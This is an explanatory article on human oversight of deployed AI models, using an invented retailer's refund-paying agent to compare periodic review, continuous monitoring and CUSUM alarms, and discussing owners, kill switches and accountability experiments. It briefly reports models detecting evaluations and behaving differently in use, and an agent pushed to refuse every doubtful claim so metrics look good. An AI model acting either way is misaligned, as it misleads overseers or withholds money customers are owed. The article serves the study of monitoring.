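# Human oversight of AI models in business use: named owners, continuous monitoring, kill switches and fallback plans

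## What it means to oversee an AI model in use

Once an AI model is serving customers or handling their accounts, human oversight is the work of noticing when it goes wrong and acting on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A shop assistant who happens to spot an odd refund is not overseeing the system in this deliberate sense, because nobody gave that person the task, the training or the means to step in.

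Oversight applies to each *deployment*, meaning one model put to one use in a business, with its data, tools and permissions. A company that uses the same model to answer customers and to screen invoices has two deployments, with different risks and perhaps different people in charge. The *provider* is the company that makes or hosts the model the business uses. An *AI agent* is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text. Agents carry more risk because a payment sent in error is harder to correct than a wrong sentence.

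### An invented retailer

A hypothetical retailer has an AI support agent that holds 10,000 conversations with customers a day. The agent resolves 8,000 of them and passes the other 2,000 to 40 staff, who handle 50 each. It can issue refunds, and 1% of all its conversations, or 100 a day, end in a refund that is for the wrong amount or goes to a customer who isn't entitled to one. The retailer knew this error rate at launch and accepted it in exchange for quick service.

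Then the provider updates the model, and the share of conversations that end in a wrong refund rises to 3%, or 300 a day. The agent still answers promptly and politely, and the retailer's engineers have not changed it.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

The retailer tested its agent honestly before launch, but the model it tested is different from the one now paying refunds. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) accept that tests before release are common and valuable. However, these tests run mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so one good answer in a test does not guarantee the next. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may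 behave differently in use.

Even if a model hasn't changed since it passed its test, it can also become less accurate after launch because of *drift*, a change over time in its inputs or in how they relate to the right answer. If the retailer starts selling furniture, customers will ask about damaged deliveries, which the agent rarely saw before. If it cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, the right answers to the same questions will change.

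Updates are a separate problem, and a business that rents its model does not control them. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report described the challenge of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" while making sure that somebody could monitor new features and check them against policy first. Rao and colleagues based the report on three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. This is good evidence that practitioners face the problem, but it cannot show how often an update makes a particular deployment worse.

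Oversight is difficult partly because the relevant knowledge is split between the provider, which knows how it built the model, and the business, which knows what customers ask of it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that both should be accountable and that information should flow in both directions. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) argues for holding the business accountable because the way a company deploys a system shapes its actual effects, and not every risk is visible beforehand. An update might well improve the model's results on the provider's own tests but make it worse at handling one retailer's refunds.

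Finally, agents meet cases that nobody tested. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, regards as a myth the idea that an agent will recognise such a case and hand it to a person. According to *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits and so may keep control when they should give it up. The 2,000 conversations that the retailer's staff receive are therefore only those the agent identified as needing a person. If the agent handles an unusual case as a routine one and pays the wrong refund, the case never reaches them.

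### Four decisions

A business therefore has to decide who is responsible for the deployment after launch, how often to check it, who or what can stop it, and what takes over when it stops.

The *model owner* is the person who answers for a deployment while it is in use, though some rules allow a whole function to hold the role. A company can check the deployment through *periodic review*, scheduled every quarter or every year, or through *continuous monitoring*, which takes measurements at short intervals and sends alarms to someone who can act. This choice largely determines the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a fault to its discovery. A *kill switch* is a control outside the model that stops a deployment or removes its power to act. The retailer might, for instance, block refunds but let the agent keep answering questions. The *fallback* is whatever serves customers when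 the agent is off, whether staff, simpler software, another model or a reduced service. It belongs in the company's *business continuity plan*, its tested plan for keeping essential services going during a disruption.

A company can handle one part of oversight well and neglect the rest. *Building an Operating Model for AI Governance After Deployment* (Sabnis, 2026) describes a typical split in which data scientists own the model's performance, engineers its deployment, a product team its adoption and a risk team the paperwork. Yet there may be no single leader with authority to investigate, pause or roll back the model, so a fault can continue even when each team does its job properly. Sabnis illustrates this with a hypothetical company rather than data. In the example, several weeks pass before anyone connects falling sales to the model.

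Naming an owner is of little use if that person cannot switch the model off. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Managers will also hesitate to use a kill switch if they have no fallback plan. If the retailer turns its agent off altogether, a team that handles 2,000 conversations a day will receive 10,000.

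In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the people affected could suffer serious harm, lighter ones elsewhere, and clear documentation in every case. An agent that only reports shop opening hours needs much less oversight than one that pays out money.

### Owner, developer, validator and auditor

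Much of the vocabulary for these jobs comes from finance. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, separates them in its *Guideline E-23*, in force from May 2027. The model owner coordinates a model's development, deployment and monitoring, and keeps its records. The developer designs, evaluates and documents the model. A reviewer, or independent validator, assesses whether the method is sound and whether the model performs as it should, and an approver decides whether the institution may use it. The owner may also be the developer or a user who relies on the model's outputs, but the review must be independent of development, presumably because developers are poor judges of whether their own models work.

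When a retailer rents its model, the developer's job is split between two companies. The provider trains the model, and the retailer's engineers write its instructions, connect it to the order system and decide which tools it may use. Either company's work can cause a wrong refund, so the named owner has to investigate both.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it published with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank arranges its departments. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about a change. Standing is easy to overlook, but without it a junior analyst at the retailer who sees that the agent's refund limit is too high may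 be unable to lower it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast, and it applies to banks rather than retailers. The retailer can still use its definitions.

The Federal Reserve describes internal audit as evaluating whether a company manages its models rigorously and whether staff carry out its policies, generally without repeating the validation. At the retailer, where the validator checks whether the agent pays the right refunds, the auditor checks whether anyone did that validation and what they did about any faults they found.

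Many companies divide oversight jobs into "three lines of defence", a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). According to the Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update*, the original first line was management controls, the second was risk and control monitoring, and the third was independent assurance from internal audit. The IIA renamed it the Three Lines Model in 2020, and its *Statements of Position* include a further revision from July 2026. The core structure remains the same in Mims (2026), *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, which describes a first line of managers and operating staff who own the risk day to day, a second line of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, and a third line of internal auditors who report to the board and make no management decisions. The model owner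 sits in the first line, and a validator usually sits in the second.

Automation has brought the first two lines closer together. *Unpicking the Three Lines*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that second-line compliance checks are now often automatic and run alongside the first line in real time. The retailer's owner and its risk team might then watch the same refund figures on the same day. They still report to different people, which is the point of having two lines, but if both depend on a single data feed, neither will be able to monitor refunds when it breaks.

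Sources disagree somewhat over whether a deployment should have one owner. Sabnis proposes three: a business owner for outcomes, a technical owner for the model's behaviour and a governance owner who makes sure that reviews happen. This division is sensible, but in Sabnis's own scenario the business owner pauses the rollout, which is close to having one owner supported by two specialists. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. In writing down the roles, they identified a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each overseer may leave the matter to the other. They did this exercise on paper and did not measure how overseers behave.

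### In the loop and on the loop

A company that has named an owner for an AI model still has to decide how closely a person follows each action. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, from the software company Atlassian, distinguishes the main arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or correct it. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. Atlassian recommends the first for high-risk or irreversible work and the second for repeatable tasks where speed matters and the company can recover from a mistake.

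*Not all humans in the loop are equal*, from the marketing newsletter chiefmartec, treats the choice as partly about which person oversees the model and how much attention they give it. Suppose a person at the retailer had to approve the outcome of every conversation the agent now resolves alone, and approving one took a tenth of the time of handling one. Each approver could get through 500 a day, so the 8,000 conversations would occupy 16 people full time. Most of what they read would be fine, which could cause *approval fatigue*, where people who must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, become less attentive.

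A business can combine the two. The retailer might let small refunds through with a person on the loop, and hold large ones for approval by a person in the loop. The 40 staff who take over difficult conversations do something different, which Atlassian calls escalation. They see only the cases the agent sends them, so their presence alone does not mean that anyone is overseeing the agent.

### What "continuous" means

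In practice, software does most of the measuring in continuous monitoring, so nobody has to watch a screen constantly. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching because their vigilance fades. The software counts refunds by the hour, adds up their value, tracks complaints and compares the results with limits the company has set. When a figure crosses a limit, the software alerts the owner or whoever is on duty, and that person investigates, restricts the agent or stops it.

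The retailer's fault shows why counting errors matters more than watching individual conversations. After the update, each wrong refund looks just like one of the 100 a day the retailer already expected, and only the rate has changed. Someone reading conversations as they came in could see several mistakes without noticing anything new. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people follow results across many cases and repair the system itself. They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual obligations. One person may work in more than one layer.

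What the software measures matters as much as how often it measures. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is running consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. The retailer's agent would pass every operational check on the day its wrong refunds tripled. Functionality is harder to measure, because software can count refunds at once but often cannot tell which were wrong. Somebody may have to check a sample by hand, or wait until the accounts don't match. Rao and colleagues list several questions as unsettled, including who should monitor, how often, and how to balance automated and human checking.

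The company also needs to decide what should happen when an alarm goes off. Sabnis suggests graded limits: a small movement prompts an investigation, while a larger one pauses the rollout, restricts the model to certain customers or sends the company back to an earlier version. The people with authority to take these steps should know they have it before an alarm goes off. If the retailer sets the limits too tightly, it will get many *false alarms*, alerts raised when nothing is wrong, and its staff will learn to ignore them. If it sets them too loosely, it will miss real faults. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can also lead people to trust a monitor that has raised no alarm. An owner who receives no alerts may conclude that the refunds are in order, even though the software measured only how quickly the agent replied.

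## How long a fault runs: periodic review and continuous monitoring compared by calculation

The main argument for continuous monitoring is that a fault does harm every day it runs, so a company that finds it sooner loses less. The retailer can estimate how much less before it has collected any data on its own agent. In some cases, by the same calculation, frequent checks gain almost nothing.

### The wait for a periodic review

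Suppose a company reviews a deployment every T days, and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day between reviews. A fault that begins just after a review runs for nearly T days, and one that begins just before the next review runs for almost no time, so the average is T/2. If the retailer reviews its agent every quarter, T is 90 days and a fault runs for 45 days on average. The update added 200 wrong refunds a day, so the retailer would pay an average of 45 × 200 = 9,000 more wrong refunds than it had accepted, and 18,000 more in the worst case.

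Engineers often use this rule for hidden faults, and *On the Mean Duration of Hidden Faults in Periodically Checked Systems* (Schneeweiss, 1976) examines how precise it is. The rule slightly underestimates the wait when faults are common, because the first fault of a quarter is then more likely to start in the earlier half. If faults begin at random, two a year on average, the average wait is about 49 days rather than 45.

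A bigger problem is that the rule assumes the review catches the fault. If each review has an independent chance p of catching it, every miss adds another T days, and the average number of misses is (1 − p)/p. So:

mean delay = T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p

With quarterly reviews that catch the fault half the time, the delay is 45 + 90 = 135 days, and the retailer pays 27,000 extra wrong refunds.

Whether a review catches a fault depends heavily on how many cases the reviewers look at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the items are faulty. The retailer's agent goes wrong in only 3% of conversations, so a random sample of 17 would contain no wrong refund about 60% of the time. Finding one would also be weak evidence of a fault, since the retailer expected 1% of conversations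 to go wrong from the start.

### An alarm on a daily sample

Now suppose the retailer's staff pick 500 conversations at random each day and grade them. At the accepted error rate of 1%, they will find five errors a day on average, but by chance they may find three one day and eight the next. The retailer therefore sets its alarm to go off at 12 or more errors in a day.

The chance of an alarm follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors when every conversation has the same chance r of being wrong. In a sample of 500, the probability of exactly j errors is:

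P(j) = 500! / (j! × (500 − j)!) × r^j × (1 − r)^(500 − j)

After the update, r is 0.03. P(0) to P(11) add up to 0.18, so the chance of 12 or more errors is 0.82. When an event has the same chance q every day, the average wait for it is 1/q days, which here is 1/0.82, or about 1.2 days. At 200 extra errors a day, that wait allows about 240 extra errors. When r is 0.01, the chance of 12 or more errors is 0.0052, so there is a false alarm about once in 190 days.

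| True error rate | Average errors in 500 | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait | Extra wrong refunds, daily alarm | Extra wrong refunds, perfect quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no fault) | 5 | 0.52% | 192 days | none | none |
| 1.2% | 6 | 1.9% | 51.5 days | 1,030 | 900 |
| 2% | 10 | 30% | 3.3 days | 330 | 4,500 |
| 3% | 15 | 82% | 1.2 days | 240 | 9,000 |

These figures assume that graders finish the same day and judge every conversation correctly. They also assume that the quarterly review always catches the fault, which makes its delay look shorter than it would be. If reviewers graded 500 conversations once a quarter and used the same limit of 12, they would catch the tripled error rate in 82% of reviews, and the average delay would be 65 days rather than 45.

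### Small faults and the cumulative sum

The daily alarm loses its advantage when the fault is small. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the alarm takes about 50 days to go off, which is no better than the average wait for a quarterly review. A quarterly review would also have difficulty detecting this rise, because reviewers would have to grade about 16,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of catching it and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

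The daily graders check 45,000 conversations a quarter, which gives them more than enough evidence, but a plain alarm uses only the current day's count. An average of six errors a day over two months is strong evidence of a fault, even though six errors on a single day is not.

The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, pools the evidence by keeping a running total of how far the daily count exceeds a reference value k. If Dₙ is the number of errors on day n, the total is:

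Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Dₙ − k)

The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset a later fault. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives a standard formula for k based on the acceptable average count and the higher average the company wants to catch. For the retailer these are 5 and 6, so k = (6 − 5) / ln(6/5), or about 5.5. The daily count normally averages about half an error below k, so the total keeps dropping back to zero. After the rise, the count averages about half an error above k, and the total tends to climb.

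Here is a short invented run, with h set at 14:

| Day | Errors found | Errors minus 5.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9 | +3.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 8 | +2.5 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 10 | +4.5 | 13 |
| 9 | 7 | +1.5 | 14.5 (alarm) |

No single day reached 12 errors, so the plain alarm would never have gone off. This run is quicker than most. With these settings, CUSUM takes about 22 days on average to catch a rise to 1.2%, by which time there have been about 440 extra wrong refunds instead of 1,030. It gives false alarms about as rarely as the plain alarm does.

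The textbook chapter gives a real example from a Motorola factory, where staff pulled on the wires in samples of 16 sensors and counted one kind of break. CUSUM signalled an increase at the tenth sample and a plain limit at the fourteenth. But the plain limit is slightly faster for large jumps, because it reacts to a single bad day. It would catch the retailer's tripled error rate in about 1.2 days, while CUSUM would need about two. Quality engineers often run both for this reason, and accept more false alarms than either would produce alone.

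A company's choice of what to measure can matter more than how it pools the results. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared methods for detecting when a language model starts producing made-up content, with every method set to the same false alarm rate. Replacing a simple error score with a better one shortened the detection delay by 12.9 tokens (words or pieces of words). Switching from a plain limit to CUSUM, which pools scores over successive tokens, then shortened it by another 4.5.

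CUSUM does not remove the need to choose a limit either. *KAISEN* (2026) used it to watch for growing unfairness in models that predict patients' risk of disease, and tried three limits over 48 runs. None caught the fault in every run. The middle limit missed it in eight runs, and all 27 of its false alarms came from five runs. The paper recommends no default and argues that each user should set the limit using data from their own deployment, weighing the harm of a delay against the work a false alarm causes.

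### False alarms across many deployments

A false alarm every 190 days is manageable, but a company with 200 such deployments, each with its own sample and limit, will average about one false alarm a day (200 × 0.0052 = 1.04).

How much this matters depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose, for illustration, that each deployment develops two serious faults a year. The company then gets about 400 real alarms a year and 380 false ones, so nearly half are false. If faults were a quarter as common, about four in five alarms would be false. False alarms lead staff to ignore alarms, and if an alarm can stop an agent by itself, each false one also takes a working service away from customers.

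A company can avoid many of these false alarms by raising the limit. With a limit of 14 errors instead of 12, the 200 deployments give about one false alarm a week, and only about a tenth of all alarms are false. The plain alarm still catches the tripled error rate in about 1.6 days. But it would take about 290 days to catch a rise to 1.2%, so the company would have to leave small faults to CUSUM or a periodic review.

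Off-the-shelf monitoring tools can raise many more false alarms than this. Many of them compare incoming data with older data instead of counting errors. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of such checks on census data that had not changed. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on fewer than two days with 200. Another detector gave almost no false alarms, but it also missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced later. Singh used only one dataset, but the results show that a monitor that rarely raises an alarm may be missing real changes.

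Language models can also be unreliable monitors. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 read summaries of ten normal days and was then asked, after each further day, whether the service had changed. In four groups of deployments, it answered yes before anything had happened in 57% to 100% of cases. The researchers had switched off its extended reasoning, so a different set-up might do better.

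### When the truth arrives late

So far the graders have known the right answer on the day. The retailer's staff can usually work it out by comparing a refund with the order record. But a bank that uses a model to approve loans may not learn for a year whether a borrower will default. The time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right is called *label delay*.

Label delay adds to the detection delay however often the company checks. If labels take 365 days to arrive, a daily check with the retailer's alarm finds the fault after about 366 days and a perfect quarterly review finds it after about 410, so checking 90 times as often shortens the wait by only about a tenth.

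*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm on the precision of a model that predicts mental-health outcomes. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct. The alarm went off soon after the model got worse if the true outcomes were available immediately. When the outcomes were delayed by a realistic period of months or years, it never went off during the simulated period.

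Late evidence may also be biased. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and the true outcome, the measured error rate is out of date but not biased. It becomes biased when the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The retailer would have a similar problem if it relied on complaints, because customers who receive too much money are less likely to complain than those who receive too little.

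In the meantime, a company can watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the kind of customer applying or in the model's confidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested three kinds of indirect check on about 590,000 online card transactions. The checks detected every change that Solozobov made to the inputs. When only the fraud labels changed, the readings stayed exactly the same, because none of the checks used the labels. A fraudster who learns to imitate ordinary customers creates much the same situation. Solozobov concludes that companies still need periodic checks against real outcomes, however many indirect signs they follow.

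### What grading costs, and when periodic review is enough

If checking a conversation takes a tenth of the time of handling one, grading a deployment's daily sample of 500 occupies one person full time, and the company with 200 deployments needs 200 graders. If checking takes as long as handling, it needs 2,000. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about regulated firms, where the cost of checking a model's work can decide whether using it pays. Checking is quick when the model copies figures out of a document, and takes longer when the checker has to make the whole judgement again.

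The retailer could spend less on review by choosing which conversations to audit. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use a confidence score to decide which decisions go to an expert. They aim to audit as few as possible while keeping unaudited errors below a set limit. The retailer would still want to review some conversations chosen at random, because a sample of doubtful cases will contain more errors than usual, so its error rate can't be compared directly with the 1% the retailer accepted.

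Software can also count refunds at almost no cost. If the agent normally issues 1,000 refunds a day, the count varies by about 30 by chance, so 200 extra in a day would stand out without any grading. But the count would also jump during a sale, and it wouldn't change if the agent paid the right customers the wrong amounts.

Between daily and quarterly there are many other intervals, and a company can calculate which is cheapest. Aven (2009), in *Optimal Test Interval for a Monotone Safety System*, sets up this problem for systems with many parts, where the owner wants the lowest long-run cost of tests, downtime and repairs. In a much simpler version, a review costs c, faults start at a rate of f per day, and each costs d for every day it runs. Reviews every T days then cost c/T a day and undetected faults cost f × d × T/2. The total is lowest when:

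T = √(2c / (f × d))

Suppose a day's grading costs the retailer $240, each wrong refund costs it $20, and a fault like the one after the update happens twice a year. Then d is $4,000, f is 2/365, and the best interval is about five days. A quarterly review costs about $990 a day in grading and undetected errors, daily grading about $250, and grading every five days about $100. For an agent that gives out shop opening hours, with one fault a year that costs $10 a day, the best interval is over four months, so periodic review is enough.

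Periodic review can also be enough for a deployment that handles few cases. An agent with 20 conversations a day needs 25 days to produce a sample of 500, so a daily check has few cases to examine. Watching each action is still justified if a single error could be very damaging. When real outcomes take a year to become known, a company gains little by checking them more than a few times a year.

The T/2 rule also assumes that faults begin at random, but many don't; the retailer's began with an update. If the provider announces its updates, the retailer can spend one day's work grading 500 conversations the day after each one and have an 82% chance of catching a tripled error rate. In a hospital example, Gaube and colleagues combine scheduled weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*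 (2026) likewise advises companies to choose between real-time, periodic and event-triggered monitoring according to risk, and to reset their alarm limits after major changes. None of this helps with unannounced updates or with customers who gradually start asking different questions.

### Faults that only a deep review can find

Some faults escape a check however often staff repeat it. If the retailer shortens its returns period but nobody updates the graders' instructions, the graders will mark late refunds as correct every day, and the CUSUM total will stay near zero. If the graders count only refunds that the agent wrongly paid, they will miss the customers it wrongly refused.

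Safety engineers have the same problem with emergency valves, which they can't fully test without shutting down the plant. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen separate the faults that a routine test can reveal from those it can't, which may stay hidden for the system's whole life unless an overhaul or a real emergency exposes them. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives illustrative figures for a valve that engineers test fully every four years. The valve has a 3.2% chance of failing when the plant needs it, and adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults that only the full test finds.

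The retailer can do the same calculation. Suppose daily grading reveals 80% of its faults, after 1.2 days on average, and only a thorough yearly review reveals the rest, after half a year on average. The average delay is then 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 182.5, or about 37 days. Grading twice as often would shorten this by half a day at most, while holding the thorough review every six months would shorten it by about 18 days.

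A badly chosen metric is probably the most common fault of this kind. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised two versions of it. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get, as when a company tracks reply times because its software already records them. The other is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the retailer judges its team by the number of wrong refunds, the team may make the agent refuse every doubtful claim. The figure on the dashboard will then improve without triggering an alarm, while customers go without money the retailer owes them. To find this fault, somebody has to read refused claims in full and ask whether the agent should be deciding them at all.

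## Whether naming one accountable person helps: the argument and the experiments

An alarm only helps if somebody acts on it. If the retailer's alarm goes off soon after the update but sits in a shared inbox for two weeks, the agent will issue 2,800 extra wrong refunds during that time. Companies usually try to prevent this by naming one person who must respond.

### The argument for one owner

People often do less when they share a task, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people work with automated aids, cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who worked alone.

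Sharing responsibility isn't always worse, though. Suppose a single owner has a 90% chance of dealing with an alarm on the day it arrives. If three managers receive the same alarm and act independently, they do as well as a group when each has only a 54% chance of acting (1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90). Three managers are safer than one unless sharing makes each of them much less likely to act, as Gaube and colleagues warned it might.

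Skitka tested whether a second person helps. In a simple flight simulator, an automated aid prompted students to respond to events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, but it did not flag six of the events. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, yet pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second manager would have other work.

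The person who receives the alarm also needs authority to act on it. Switching off refunds will annoy customers and make work for staff, so an employee who isn't sure they're allowed to will probably ask first. If the question goes to a committee that meets every 30 days, it will wait 15 days on average, and the retailer will issue 3,000 extra wrong refunds in that time.

### Whether a single owner is a fiction

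The consultancy Crowe takes the opposite view. Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, argue that no single function can own AI risk because the work spans too many functions. Customer service might deploy a chatbot that data scientists trained, engineers monitor and a compliance team governs. When it fails, the cause is usually a handoff that each team thought was another team's responsibility. Naming one owner on the organisation chart then makes that person responsible in name only.

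They would divide the job instead. The business unit would answer for the model's performance and whether the use is appropriate, the technology team for testing and drift, the compliance or legal team for fairness and regulation, and the risk team for recording incidents and coordinating repairs. Their evidence is mainly professional experience and remarks from a webinar with financial services leaders, one of whom said that nobody on their AI committee wanted to sign off on risk. Crowe also sells advice on AI governance. The remarks show that the problem exists, but they support the argument for a single owner equally well.

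Much of this disagreement is about scope. Minard and Mellendorf write about AI risk across a whole company, whereas a model owner answers for one deployment. One person at the retailer couldn't own every risk from every model, but could own the decision about whether the support agent should be paying refunds today. Minard and Mellendorf do want companies to set triggers in advance for pausing a system and to name who can act on them. They warn that governance is "a theater" if nobody can stop a system, and that it blocks everything if everybody can. Their proposal, like Sabnis's division into three owners, comes close to having one owner for each deployment.

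Their objection still has some force. The retailer's owner can't inspect the provider's training and may not hear about an update until it is live. The owner also sleeps, takes holidays and eventually resigns, while the agent answers customers all night. The retailer therefore needs a deputy with the same powers and a rota showing who is on duty, so that one person is in charge at any time, even if that person changes.

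A business owner may also have reasons not to act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that nobody oversee an AI agent if they benefit from having its output approved. For example, a customer service manager whose bonus depends on quick replies has an interest in leaving the agent on. Letting the risk team stop the agent as well would reduce the problem, but the company would have to make clear that the owner still has a duty to act.

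### Blame without control

A more serious objection is that the owner may become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the way blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system when it failed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the system is protected at the expense of the person nearest to it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses a similar term, *liability sponge*, for an overseer who is held liable for failures they could not have prevented.

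This could happen at the retailer. If the provider changes the model without notice and the owner receives only a monthly report, the agent could pay thousands of extra wrong refunds before the next report arrives. Looking back, senior managers may overestimate what the owner could have done and blame someone who had good reason to trust the system.

Without authority, time and information, an owner can't stop a fault, so naming one is useless to the company and unfair to the owner. The owner needs permission to switch off refunds without asking anyone, enough working hours to investigate alarms, and direct access to the graders' results and the provider's update notices. If a competent person with the same powers and information would have missed the fault, the blame belongs with whoever designed the job. The company can still hold the owner to account for things they control, such as how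 quickly they responded to an alarm.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Even a well-equipped owner may pay less attention because software is already monitoring for problems. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students used the flight simulator, half with the automated aid and half without. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail but that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no warning of six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

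Students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it, because the aid helped with everything it detected. An alarm on wrong refunds would probably have a similar effect on the retailer's owner, who would catch more of the faults it measures and fewer of the others.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average even though their gauges or map showed otherwise. Psychologists call this a *commission error*. An *omission error* is failing to notice something because the machine gave no warning. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it fits the idea that automation weakens a person's sense of ownership.

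In the experiment with pairs, telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid did not significantly reduce errors, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen each time. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events when the aid gave no warning.

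### Whether accountability makes people check

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to somebody else. By these definitions, a job title makes the agent's owner at the retailer responsible, and that person becomes accountable when they expect someone to ask why refunds rose last week and what they did about it.

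Students seem to check more when they expect to explain themselves. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students held accountable for certain aspects of their performance in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors, both of omission and commission. Wilkins found only one other published study of accountability in people who work with automation, and it also showed a benefit. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a simulation alongside an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

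When researchers tried the same approach with professional pilots, giving some of them instructions meant to make them accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports this pattern for both students and commercial pilots.

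Feeling accountable may not have caused the pilots' better performance. The experimenters didn't assign that feeling, and a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check the instruments. Professional pilots may also already have a strong sense of duty that an experimenter's instruction can't increase. The same may be true of experienced managers, so naming them as owners might change their behaviour less than it would change a student's.

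The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An owner who explains an incident from memory could make the same mistake in good faith, so the company should compare the explanation with the logs.

In a more recent experiment that is closer to office work, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose among job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received only general information, another also learned that the system could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. People who learned about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly than those with only general information, but people who learned about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

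This is probably the best evidence that announcing ownership is not enough. It doesn't contradict the student experiments, because telling people a decision is theirs is different from telling them they will have to defend it. Together with Skitka's training result, it suggests that the retailer should show its owner and graders real examples of the agent's mistakes, such as refunds for items outside the returns period, instead of reminding them how important their job is.

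The retailer could add accountability by having the owner explain the refund figures to the risk team every week. The audience may matter. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) that found accountability helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know their audience. Few managers are in that position, and an owner who reports to someone known to favour the agent may look for reasons to keep it running.

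### People who check and still miss the fault

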